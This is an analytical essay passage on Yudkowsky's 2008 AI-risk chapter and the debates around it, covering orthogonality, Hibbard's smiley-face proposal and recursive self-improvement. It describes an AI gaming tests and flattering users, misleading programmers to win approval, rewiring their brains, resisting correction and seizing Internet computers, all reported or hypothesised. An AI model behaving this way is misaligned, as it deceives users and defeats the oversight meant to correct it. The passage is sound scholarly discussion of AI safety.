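### Intelligence and IQ

Yudkowsky thinks people also misjudge AI because the word "intelligence" makes them think of Einstein. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor Spearman's *g*, which measures differences between people. Yudkowsky is interested in the general ability that nearly all people share and other species lack, which let humans build cities and walk on the Moon. He compares *g* to differences of a few millimetres in height among a species of giants.

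The mistake makes a superhuman AI sound like a very good mathematician locked in a box. The draft illustrates the stereotype with a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of 120, which seems to show that intelligence doesn't matter much. Yudkowsky replies that the executive's social skills are in the brain too, "not the liver", and that no chimpanzee runs a company. An AI that was superhuman in his sense might be extraordinarily persuasive, or good at long-term strategy. He adds that picturing Bismarck instead of Einstein wouldn't help, because the whole range from a village idiot to either man is a small dot on the scale from an amoeba to a human.

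That scale has no units, so nobody can check how small the dot is, but the genetic argument gives some support to the idea that it is small. If general intelligence is a complex adaptation, almost everyone must have all of it, and differences between individuals are comparatively minor adjustments.

Yudkowsky replies to people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun that this is "as if guns had grown on trees". Humans had no impressive claws or teeth, and they beat lions and wolves by inventing a different kind of fight. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence is useless against force, but it doesn't show that one clever machine would win. Guns took thousands of years and a great many people to invent, and a new AI would arrive in a world where humans already owned them. Kraus similarly says that intelligence is not the same as power, and that developers and laboratories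 can put obstacles in an AI's way. Yudkowsky's arguments about how much an AI could do alone, and how quickly, come later in the chapter.

### Giant cheesecakes

Yudkowsky argues that people underrate what an AI could do, but he also warns against assuming that an AI will do something just because it can. He calls this mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them, because the AI might have no motive to make them.

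He finds this mistake on both sides of the debate. Pessimists argue that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity. Optimists argue that somebody should, because it could invent treatments that save millions of lives. Both arguments leave out the premise that the AI would decide to do these things. His third example is the worry that AI will become better than people at every job, leaving them to starve or watch television. He says the missing premise is that the AI will decide to perform those jobs.

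The job example is the weakest. Employers could put machines to work without the machines wanting anything, so people would make the decision that matters. The same is true of some medical research. The fallacy applies best to an AI that acts on its own, as the pessimist imagines. Even then, the pessimist has a better reply than Yudkowsky allows at this point, because *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a reason why motives might partly follow from ability. An agent with almost any long-term goal is more likely to achieve it if it continues to exist and keeps that goal, so agents with very different goals would tend to protect their existence and their goals. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It doesn't prove that an AI would attack anyone, but it strengthens the inference from "could" to "would".

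### What an optimization process is

Yudkowsky admits that dividing a mind into capability and motive is a little anthropomorphic. The division is useful for thinking about people, but a machine's mind might not split so neatly. He therefore introduces a more general idea, the optimization process, which is a system that can hit a very small target among a vast number of possibilities and so produce an orderly result in the real world.

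A Toyota Corolla illustrates the definition. Its atoms could be arranged in an enormous number of ways, and hardly any of them would make a drivable car. Someone assembling molecules at random would not get one in many times the age of the universe. The designers found one of these rare arrangements, so design is an optimization process, even though the Corolla isn't the best possible car. Natural selection also produces rare arrangements that work, such as eyes and wings, but it has no mind. Yudkowsky therefore places it outside the space of minds but inside the larger space of optimization processes.

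The idea is useful because an observer can sometimes predict where such a process will end up without being able to predict its steps. Yudkowsky imagines visiting a distant city where a friend drives him to the airport. He doesn't know the streets and can't predict the turns, yet he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of town and took a completely different route. He uses "target" for the outcome that a process steers towards.

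The passenger is confident only because he knows where the friend means to go. Nobody starts with that knowledge about an AI, and a driver's skill wouldn't help a passenger who was wrong about the destination. Yudkowsky therefore thinks people should stop trying to predict what AIs in general will do, such as curing cancer or sending out robot armies, and instead build one particular optimization process whose good effects they have sound reasons to expect. He also urges readers not to think up reasons why an arbitrary process would be friendly. Natural selection is neither hostile nor friendly to people, and biologists who expected it to be kind were disappointed.

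### How much of the orthogonality thesis is here

In the 2012 paper, which quotes the magazine-cover passage, Bostrom turned this line of thought into a formal claim, the orthogonality thesis. It states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictures a graph of intelligence against goals, where nearly every point is a possible agent. One such agent is extremely intelligent and wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

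Much of this is already in the 2008 chapter. Yudkowsky explicitly says that an artificial mind need not have human motives, and his cheesecake argument depends on ability and desire being different things. But he doesn't claim that goals can vary freely at every level of intelligence. He came closest in the draft, where the illustrator replies that being smarter would give an alien no reason to adopt human tastes, but he cut that reply before publication.

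He also offers no defence against philosophers who think that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and be moved to do it. Bostrom answers them by appealing to David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and then argues that the thesis doesn't need Hume to be correct. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. If full rationality requires something more, such as sensitivity to moral facts, a machine could be dangerous without it.

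Bostrom and Yudkowsky differ in how they treat capability and motive. Yudkowsky warns that separating them is a human way of looking at things, whereas Bostrom makes them the axes of his graph. Bostrom does allow that some minds could be so alien that they contain nothing like beliefs and desires, and he lists exceptions that Yudkowsky doesn't discuss, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal.

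In 2016 Yudkowsky stated the thesis in full in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on the blog EconLog. He wrote that intelligence can serve any compact goal and that AIs are "not automatically nice". He added that moral internalism is false, by which he meant that recognising a moral truth is not enough to make an agent act on it.

### Which minds will engineers build?

Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but called this "a flimsy reason to worry", since no creature or group is automatically nice, including humanity. He argued that Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, which he found plausible only because governments would build such machines on purpose. His position was not entirely consistent, because he had also agreed that an AI needn't hate people to harm them. A commenter pointed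 out that this makes dangerous AIs sound easy to build by accident. Still, Caplan had found the weak step in Yudkowsky's argument, because a vast space of possible minds shows that benevolence is not guaranteed but does not show which minds engineers will build.

Yudkowsky's own Corolla example shows the difficulty. Nearly every arrangement of a car's atoms is useless, but the next car from the factory will still start because Toyota doesn't pick arrangements at random. Bostrom notes that his thesis is about what is logically possible, so a person can accept it and still expect the first powerful AIs to be harmless or lethal. The argument therefore depends on how engineers search the space of possible designs and whether they can recognise what they have found.

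The blogger segyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, rejects any argument from the size of a space of possibilities, because things that work tend to resemble each other. Hands and feet have much the same bones in a slightly different arrangement, and the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96 per cent similar. Engineers also start from designs that already work, and most leading AI systems today are neural networks of the same general type, trained on much of the same text. They look more like a natural class than Yudkowsky's map would suggest.

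More specifically, Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that people's values form through processes fairly similar to those behind current AI. He expects AI systems to occupy only a small corner of the space of possible minds, as humans do, because such systems differ mainly in their training data. Chatbots train mostly on human writing. A program that has learned from trillions of words about what people love, fear and regret seems unlikely to have goals as remote from ours as counting sand.

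Yudkowsky has not accepted this. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares say that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them, and that the result could be "an alien mechanical mind". They argue that companies train these systems to succeed at tasks, and that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things. They compare this with human appetite. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but humans ended up craving ice cream, which did not exist when the craving evolved. Training that rewards helpfulness could likewise give a system strange goals that appear only in new circumstances.

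A system can also know about human values without having them. To predict the next line of a detective novel, a program must represent the thoughts of both the murderer and the detective, but it needn't share the aims of either. Human writing probably does make a system much better at understanding what people mean, something Yudkowsky's readers in 2008 had reason to doubt a machine could do. It is harder to establish whether the writing also determines what the system tries to bring about.

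Kraus thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading because no engineer supervised evolution. Developers can pause training, test a system with awkward cases and change it, and they have to satisfy customers and the law. He adds that AI has so far descended from comparatively harmless chat assistants. That point was already weakening when he wrote, since businesses were trying to build agents that act more independently, as his own review mentions. His point about supervision is stronger, because engineers have an advantage over evolution if their tests can reveal a bad goal before the system can do much damage. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that tests can do this, arguing that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. Kraus replies that they never explain why the change from one to the other should be so sharp.

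Bostrom suggested in a 2012 paper that people could predict an AI's motives from the competence of its designers, or from inheritance if its makers had copied a particular human brain. Neither method suits a chatbot well, because its makers did not write down its goals, and it learned from what people wrote but is not a copy of any one person. Even if it closely resembled people, that would be only partly reassuring, since the writing it learned from includes the work of swindlers and tyrants.

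## How could an AI built with good intentions still do harm?

Nothing guarantees that an AI will care about people, so Yudkowsky wants researchers to learn how to build one that does. That is the aim of Friendly AI. In 2001 he had offered a design for such a machine, but the 2008 chapter is more modest. In it he writes that "it would be nice if we knew how to build a nice AI", answers people who think it can't be done, and then describes two ways in which well-meaning builders could fail.

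### Could an AI remove its own good intentions?

People often tell Yudkowsky that Friendly AI is impossible because a powerful AI could edit its own program and delete any constraint. He calls this a Giant Cheesecake Fallacy because it assumes the AI would do something just because it could. Yudkowsky would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that other people not die. Similarly, an AI that cared about people would judge any change to its goals by its existing goals, and it would refuse a change that led it to hurt them. Yudkowsky and colleagues later made the same argument using Gandhi as the person offered the pill.

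The objection also assumes that an AI has wishes of its own, which the constraints hold back. Yudkowsky answers this in his essay *Ghosts in the Machine*: "You just build the conscience, and that is the AI." If the whole program works out what is good for people and does it, there are no separate selfish wishes to hold back.

The pill argument works for an AI that has settled goals and can foresee the effects of a change, but it works less well for one with conflicting goals. Smokers often want to stop wanting cigarettes, and many would take a pill that did that. Engineers create a similar conflict when they add a safety rule to a system that already pursues something else. The argument is therefore a reason to build in good goals from the start, but it gives little reassurance about rules added later. It also implies that an AI with bad goals would try to keep them.

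An AI might also damage its goals by accident while rewriting itself. Yudkowsky compares this problem to designing a chip that engineers had to prove correct because they couldn't patch it afterwards. A simple checker tests every step of such a proof, so a proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten, while a person reading the longer proof would probably miss an error. Yudkowsky suggests that a true AI might combine a person's inventiveness with the checker's reliability, and could then rewrite itself many times and still be sure of keeping its goals.

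The comparison with chip design leaves out the hardest part, which is specifying the AI's goals. Engineers can prove that a chip multiplies correctly because they can define multiplication exactly, but nobody has defined exactly what being good for humanity means. If the goals were wrong to begin with, a proof that the AI would keep them would make things worse.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have solved these problems. He argues that anyone who calls Friendly AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design for a mind, including human minds, and some humans are nice and wish they were nicer. That is a fair reply to a claim of strict impossibility, but no human has ever rewritten a brain from scratch, so the existence of kind people isn't evidence that kindness would survive the rewriting. He thinks the most likely outcome is that the problem has a solution but nobody gets around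 to finding it in time.

### Building the wrong thing

Yudkowsky sorts the failures into two rough, overlapping categories. In a philosophical failure, the builders make the machine they intended, but it was the wrong thing to build and so helps nobody. In a technical failure, the machine does not work the way its builders think it does. He reused much of this material in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. The philosopher Colin Allen wrote a commentary on the chapter in 2012.

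Yudkowsky uses communism as an example of a philosophical failure. He writes that the first communists were idealists who expected workers to have shorter hours, more money and happier lives, and that they did not have the Soviet Union as a warning. He then asks readers to imagine someone programming an AI to bring about communism, libertarianism or another favourite system, sincerely believing that it will lead to utopia.

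Yudkowsky divides the choice of communism into a prediction that it will make people happier and richer, and a judgement that this would be good. A capable AI could correct a false prediction. If programmers had built an AI before Copernicus and told it that the Sun goes round the Earth, it could have discovered their mistake by reasoning well from evidence. But an AI whose programmers had fixed communism as its goal might learn that communism was making people miserable and continue anyway, because they had not given it the goal of making people happier and richer.

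Yudkowsky recommends programming an AI with the goal rather than the steps for reaching it. Someone who wants a chess program that plays better than they do must make it search for winning moves, because if they chose the moves themselves it would play no better than they do. They can then predict that it will win but not which moves it will make, just as the passenger on the way to the airport can predict the destination but not the turns. Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about a man called Fred, who wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. If the diamond is in box B, giving Fred box A doesn't really help him.

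The advice is good, but the rules of chess define winning exactly, whereas people disagree about the goals of politics as well as about predictions. Some value equality for its own sake, and others value liberty. The more freedom an AI has to choose its means, the more important it is to specify its end exactly right. Yudkowsky doubts that an AI programmer who knew decision theory would make the communist's mistake, which he blames on a lack of technical knowledge.

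### The network that learned the weather

To illustrate technical failure, Yudkowsky retells a story that people in AI have told for decades. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers had 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on 50 of each until it classified them all correctly. It could have done this by memorising the pictures, so they tested it on the other 100, and it got every one right. Guessing would do that less than once in a billion billion billion attempts.

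The network then did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their test was still sensible, and it showed that the network had learned something general. But it could not show what that was, because all 200 photographs had the same flaw. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky explains that past success gives no statistical guarantee of future success unless the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

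Yudkowsky says in a footnote that the tank story may be apocryphal, and it almost certainly is. *Detecting Tanks* (2015), by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, traces it to a 1992 article in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus calls it a "legend". Dreyfus told it again that year in a book, in almost the same words, but left out "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, collects versions that differ in nearly every detail. The tanks are American in some and Soviet in others, and the network detects clouds, shadows or differences in how the film was developed.

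The story probably began as a question. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, included in a discussion titled *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting about fifty years earlier where someone presented a network that could find tanks in photographs. Fredkin had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't say that anyone had checked. Branwen thinks the talk was about work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964, and he found that they had already looked into correcting pictures for brightness.

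Such failures happen. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky recalled a friend in Italy who had trained a machine to tell Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the two groups had different notes in the bottom corner of the page, which was enough to separate them. Animals can make the same mistake. A contributor to the discussion that includes Fredkin's email sat on the floor while teaching their dog to roll over. When they gave the command from a chair, the dog shuffled to the right and crashed into a wall.

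Branwen thinks a modern image network would be much less likely to sort pictures by the weather instead of by whether they show tanks. Engineers now vary the brightness and colour of training pictures, and they often use millions of pictures from many sources. He would rather people worried about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. Yudkowsky worried about that too, and used the tank story mainly to introduce it.

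### A galaxy of smiley faces

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to make superintelligent machines love people. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire" what those machines had learned into more powerful ones, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when they were not. This is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to favour actions that earn it a reward.

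Yudkowsky asks whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligence whose reward came from that network might cover the galaxy in molecule-sized smiley faces.

The danger would be hidden at first. Suppose an AI earns one point for every smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by doing useful work for its ten programmers, so it earns ten points at a time and seems successful. A much stronger AI could build a trillion molecular smiling faces and earn a trillion points, losing only ten if all the programmers frowned in horror. The programmers could not have trained this behavior out of it earlier, because the weak AI never made such a face, so nobody had a reason to mark one as "not a smile". By the time it could make them, it might also be clever enough to stop anyone from changing it.

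Hibbard wasn't the only person to make this kind of proposal. Yudkowsky (2006) told him in an email on 6 June that the book's editors wanted quotations from named people. Most of the arguments Yudkowsky was answering came from conversations and mailing lists, while Hibbard had published his in a peer-reviewed journal.

Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never suggested using a network like the Army's, and that engineers able to build a superintelligence could build one that recognised expressions better than people do. He later added that reinforcement learning is a general description of a problem, which many different algorithms can solve, and counted evolution and the scientific method as examples (Hibbard, 2006). He thought the failure of one primitive network was no evidence against the whole approach.

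He was right about reinforcement learning in general. But his 2001 plan included a part that learned to recognise happiness from examples, and any system that learns from examples can learn the wrong thing. Yudkowsky's argument relied only on that part.

Hibbard's best-known objection, made in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), is that Yudkowsky's story contradicts itself, because its AI is clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

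Yudkowsky (2006) had already answered this by email on 12 June. Any computer can tell two pictures apart by comparing the files, but it is hard to get one to sort pictures as its builders would. He imagines training an AI on three pictures of smiles and twelve of dogs, cats, boats and a car. The rule "smiling human faces" sorts all fifteen correctly, but so does "anything with an upturned curve below two dots". The two rules disagree only about a smiley face, which isn't among the training pictures.

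*Magical Categories* calculates how many rules could separate pictures of smiles from all other pictures. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible pictures. The number of ways to divide them into two groups is 2 to the power of *that* number. No realistic set of examples could narrow these down to one rule, so the result depends on which rules the learning system tends to favour.

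Hibbard replied that people routinely agree about such things. An AI rewarded for agreeing with people "will learn to classify in agreement with the human consensus", and nobody thinks a molecular smiley face is a human being. This was a good reply, because we can't infer which rule a learner will choose from the number of possible rules, just as we can't infer which kind of mind engineers will build from the number of possible minds.

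But there is no consensus about cases nobody has faced. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American with severe brain damage whose life support became a national controversy. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder, because the Greeks never had to decide such a case. A superintelligence would presumably create many situations that were just as new.

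### Knowing and caring

The charge of contradiction also fails because Hibbard's 2001 plan separates the part of the AI that recognises happiness from the part that controls the galaxy. Simple machines learn to recognise happiness, and engineers lock in the result before the AI becomes clever. The clever part may know that a smiley face isn't a happy person, but its reward comes from the simple part, so that knowledge gives it no reason to stop making smiley faces. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds against the plan Hibbard had published.

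Hibbard had already abandoned that plan. In 2004 he proposed that the AI should never stop learning to recognise humans and their happiness, with people's agreement as the reward, and that human happiness should then be the reward for everything else it did. Hibbard (2006) said in an email on 7 June that he now rejected hard-wiring, and he asked Yudkowsky to quote the newer paper. Yudkowsky refused because the paper had no passage that would make as much sense to outsiders, but he added a footnote about the change. He had already told Hibbard that he saw no relevant difference between the two plans.

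The second plan fixes the main fault of the first, because an AI that kept learning could correct an early mistake about smiley faces. But it gives the AI a reason to influence the people whose agreement it needs. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay suggests that such an AI might mass-produce things it counted as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

The same essay has a better argument than the one in the chapter. Even if Hibbard succeeded completely and the AI's idea of a smile matched his own in every case, Yudkowsky says that a sufficiently powerful machine would tear off somebody's face, fix the mouth in a smile and mass-produce copies. The AI would be doing what its builders asked, but they rewarded smiles when they wanted happiness. It would not have learned the wrong concept, as the tank classifier did when it learned to recognise weather, so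 more training pictures would not help.

Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design if he thought reinforcement learning must lead to an unfriendly AI. In Hibbard's design, the AI would treat death as the worst possible unhappiness, so it would have no reason to kill unhappy people. It would average happiness across everyone, so it would have no reason simply to create more people. It would also give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky compared this to "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", said it had nothing to do with his criticism and declined to discuss it. The request was reasonable, and answering it would have made the printed chapter stronger.

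The two men's views later became closer. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) listed affiliations with the University of Wisconsin and MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. He credited Yudkowsky with being "at the forefront of warning" about the harm that simple instructions could cause. He still wanted AI to learn human values statistically, because he thought people could not describe them adequately with rules.

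By then Hibbard also had an answer to the problem of AI influencing its judges. His design evaluates what happens at one time by the values people hold at another, so an AI that had to satisfy last year's values would gain nothing by altering people's brains this year. But he doubted that anyone could prove an AI would be ethical, and he proposed estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible. This approach is much closer to how companies test AI today than to the chip proofs.

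### "Do what I mean"

An AI will correct its builders' mistakes only if they have built it to do so. Yudkowsky expected readers to object that the AI would know what its makers meant. Programmers have an old joke about an instruction called DWIM, or "do what I mean", which would make a computer do what they intended instead of what they typed, but no ordinary computer has it. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that nobody hands an AI its code to look over and return if it seems wrong, because "the AI *is* the code".

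He thinks programmers might manage this with enough effort, but they could also get it wrong. Suppose they define "do what I mean" as making the programmers as satisfied as possible with the code. A superintelligence might then rewrite the programmers' brains so that they were completely satisfied.

Some years later the AI researcher Richard Loosemore took Hibbard's side in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He notes that Yudkowsky had come to call it "an extremely good idea" for an AI to check its plans with its programmers, and asks why such an AI would rewire their brains "before asking them if it was okay to do the rewiring". Loosemore thinks Yudkowsky assumes that the AI puts efficiency above everything else, and he thinks designers could easily give efficiency a low priority.

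Loosemore is right about the order of events. If the AI must get permission before it does anything, it must get permission before it touches anyone's brain, and the programmers would say no. Yudkowsky's example works only if the AI is trying to maximise approval. An AI that treats approval as a condition for acting is different and probably safer.

An AI that maximises the programmers' satisfaction will prefer rewired brains because they score higher, even if it doesn't care about efficiency. Loosemore's checking rule also needs definitions of what an action is, how much the AI must explain and what counts as a free answer. An AI could get the programmers to agree to a plan by describing it misleadingly. These problems look more manageable than defining happiness, but changing the order of a list doesn't solve them.

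More broadly, Loosemore complains that people like Yudkowsky imagine an AI that never doubts its own conclusions, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that any AI as clever as its makers would know that its ideas are imprecise and its reasoning can go wrong, so it ought to suspect an error when everyone protested about the smiley faces.

Intelligence could help an AI notice errors about facts. An AI whose goal was to produce smiles might doubt whether a particular factory would produce them. But it would have no reason to doubt that it *should* produce smiles unless its designers had also made it uncertain about that. Designing an AI this way is a promising idea, but intelligence alone would not make it uncertain about its goal.

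Loosemore blames the imaginary disasters on one type of AI, which reasons logically from explicit statements and maximises a single number. He prefers systems in which many simple parts adjust to one another, as he thinks they do in the brain, so that no single badly worded goal can ruin everything. He says nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical type, while about seven billion of the other type already existed in the form of human beings. Today's leading AI systems are much closer to the type he prefers, and they take account of context as he hoped. His human examples are less reassuring, because some people understand exactly what others want and cheat them anyway.

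### What language models have changed

Unlike any program from 2008, modern chatbots usually work out what people mean, even when a question is badly worded. If someone asks how to make everybody smile, a chatbot will suggest jokes and kindness. It can also explain why nobody would want a galaxy full of smiley faces.

Critics therefore say that the smiley-face argument has failed. They point out that Yudkowsky described a machine that learned only a shallow imitation of happiness, not one that understood happiness and ignored it. His later writing helps their case. In *Magical Categories* he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning that people would struggle to convey the exact boundaries of an idea like "good" to a machine. Language models have learned many such boundaries from ordinary writing. Hibbard came closer to predicting this when he wrote that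 "brute intelligence can produce classifications that agree with the general human consensus".

The other side answers that an AI's knowledge was never the main issue. Yudkowsky had agreed in 2006 that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from human smiles, but he denied that a clever mind would "automatically *classify* the instances the way you want them to". He later added that if a superintelligence did not confuse smiles with happiness, this would count against Hibbard's plan. Hibbard meant to reward smiles, so the AI would keep producing them, knowing they weren't happiness.

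Both sides can find support in what Yudkowsky wrote because he made two claims and didn't always distinguish them. The first was that an AI would probably learn the wrong idea from its examples. This has held up poorly, at least for everyday ideas learned from very large amounts of training data. The second, that an AI might know what people want and still pursue something else, has held up much better.

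The clearest evidence for the second claim is that AI models exploit the way tests are scored. For example, a programming task may come with automatic tests that decide whether the model has succeeded, and a model can sometimes write code that passes them without doing the job. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, described a recent case in its June 2026 post on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Models this capable can generally explain that the user wants code that works. If a model knows this and cheats anyway, improving its understanding won't solve the problem.

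Such harm is unsurprising given how models are trained. Companies often ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer, and then reward the model for answers that the second network rates highly. Hibbard proposed a very similar method in 2004. It has produced useful and mostly well-behaved assistants, a better result than Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard would lead readers to expect. But these assistants can also flatter their users, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

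A model that cheats on a programming test is a long way from one that dismantles the galaxy. Some researchers prefer to compare training with breeding animals. If careful people bred animals for friendliness over many generations, the animals would probably be friendly in situations like those the breeders had tested. They might stop being friendly only once they became far more capable than any animal the breeders had known. This is the same change of context that Yudkowsky described, but the breeding comparison gives the builders much more room to succeed before it happens.

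In the chapter, Yudkowsky described an AI that seems to work perfectly until it is too powerful to correct, whereas today's models misbehave while people can still catch and retrain them. This helps only if retraining removes the tendency to cheat. It might remove only the kinds of cheating that testers know how to find, and the test scores would look the same either way.

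## Why does the chapter expect AI to improve suddenly, and has that held up?

Yudkowsky expected people to have little time to catch and retrain a misbehaving AI, because he thought that an AI able to improve itself might go from weaker than its programmers to far stronger within weeks, after years of little apparent progress. He gives his reasons in section 8 of his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's book. Sections 9 and 10 cover the role of computers and what such an AI could do.

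### Improving the improver

Yudkowsky's main reason is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI would rewrite its own program and get better at rewriting it each time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit him with popularising the phrase and think he may have coined it, though he was extending Good's argument.

Yudkowsky thinks an AI might make a huge jump after passing some threshold, because it could rewrite the part of itself that does the improving. People also learn things that help them learn more, but he notes that their brains are much the same as they were 10,000 years ago. Language and science gave the brain far better material to work with but did not change its structure or speed. Evolution has a similar limit. It has produced ever more complicated animals, but always by blind mutation and selection. Sexual reproduction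 sped this up by recombining genes, but evolution still could not plan ahead.

The distinction between giving a mind better material and improving the mind itself is less sharp than Yudkowsky makes it. A team of scientists with a library and computers can solve problems that no unaided brain could, and one could fairly call the team and its tools a better thinker than any of its members. Much of the later debate is about whether that kind of improvement differs from an AI editing its own code.

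### The Chicago pile

Sceptics pointed out that AI research had progressed slowly for decades. Yudkowsky answers with the example of the first nuclear reactor, taken from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. In 1933, when physicists needed hours or weeks to split a few nuclei, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine". In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

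Splitting a uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The average number of neutrons from one split that go on to cause another is called k. When k is below 1 the chain reaction dies away, and when it is above 1 the reaction grows. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers. The crew finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December, with neutron-absorbing rods in place to suppress the reaction. The next day Fermi had them draw out the last rod in small steps, and after each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3.25 in the afternoon he ordered the rod out another foot and predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing. He let the pile run for 28 minutes. The radiation doubled every two minutes, so by the end it was about 16,000 times as strong.

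Yudkowsky gives k for that run as 1.0006 and asks the reader to compare it with 0.9994. Suppose each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements. The total, counting the first, is 1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² and so on, which adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667. At 1.0006, each round of improvements is slightly larger than the one before, so the total grows without limit, and the size of a round doubles about every 1,155 rounds.

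| Rounds so far | Total improvements at 0.9994 | Total improvements at 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 752 | 1,370 |
| 10,000 | 1,663 | about 670,000 |

After 100 rounds an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart. Yudkowsky points out that the physicists added uranium slowly and steadily, but the pile's behaviour changed completely when k passed 1. He also warns against confusing the speed of AI research with the speed of an AI. Building the first pile took years, but the reaction, once started, ran at the speed of neutrons.

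By his own figures, passing the threshold isn't enough for a sudden leap, because the pace also depends on how long a round takes. Fewer than one in a hundred neutrons come out about ten seconds late, but they stretch the average round to about a tenth of a second, so 1,155 rounds took about two minutes. If the pile had not needed the late neutrons, a round would have lasted a ten-thousandth of a second and the radiation would have doubled about ten times a second. If a round of AI improvement takes six months, because someone has to train and test a new model each time, doubling at the same factor of 1.0006 would take nearly 580 years.

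A jump within weeks therefore needs very short rounds, or a k far above 1. Yudkowsky assumes short rounds because he pictures a program editing itself at the speed of transistors. He says little in these sections about whether k would stay constant. It might fall as an AI used up the easy improvements, whereas Fermi's uranium didn't become harder to split during the experiment.

### Homo sapiens and a sudden purchase

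Yudkowsky also has reasons to expect a leap that don't depend on an AI rewriting itself. Natural selection acted on our ancestors fairly steadily for millions of years and gradually enlarged their brains. Then, a few tens of thousands of years ago, their intelligence passed some threshold and they went "from caves to skyscrapers in the blink of an evolutionary eye". Human programmers improving an AI at a steady rate might see a similarly sudden leap in its abilities.

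This fits poorly with his remark that our brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years. Skyscrapers, and nearly everything else that makes the leap impressive, came after the brain had largely stopped changing, as people accumulated knowledge and shared it among millions. Yudkowsky could reply that chimpanzees never began to accumulate much knowledge, so the change in the brain must have come first. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the progress that follows crossing a threshold of intelligence can take a very long time.

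He also imagines a company whose promising demonstration attracts 100 million dollars in venture capital, which it uses to buy a thousand times as much computing power. He doubts this would make the AI anything like a thousand times as intelligent. But human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' (six times in the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning), so he thinks a modest increase in hardware might allow a large improvement in software. An AI might also get extra hardware by taking over computers on the Internet.

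Some jumps might only look sudden. If all human intelligence fits within a small part of a long scale, an AI could improve slowly and steadily past mice and chimpanzees while people kept calling it stupid, then go from below the village idiot to above Einstein within a month or so. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this exact scenario, because he doesn't think the improvement will be steady.

He later writes that sharp jumps are the "dominant probability", though he admits he cannot calculate it. He adds that assuming large jumps is the cautious choice, because an AI designed to stay friendly through rapid growth should also stay friendly through slow growth. That is a sensible reason to design for large jumps, but it isn't evidence that they will happen.

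### How much smarter, and how much faster

Yudkowsky sorts the ways people picture a smarter-than-human AI into three families of metaphor, all of which he calls unreliable. People who start from differences between individuals imagine a genius that patents inventions, makes money on the stock market or leads a political movement. People who start from history imagine an AI that quickly invents what humanity might have in a hundred or a thousand years, such as interstellar travel. People who start from differences between species imagine an AI whose abilities might look like magic to us, just as a wolf cannot understand how a gun works or how anyone could make one.

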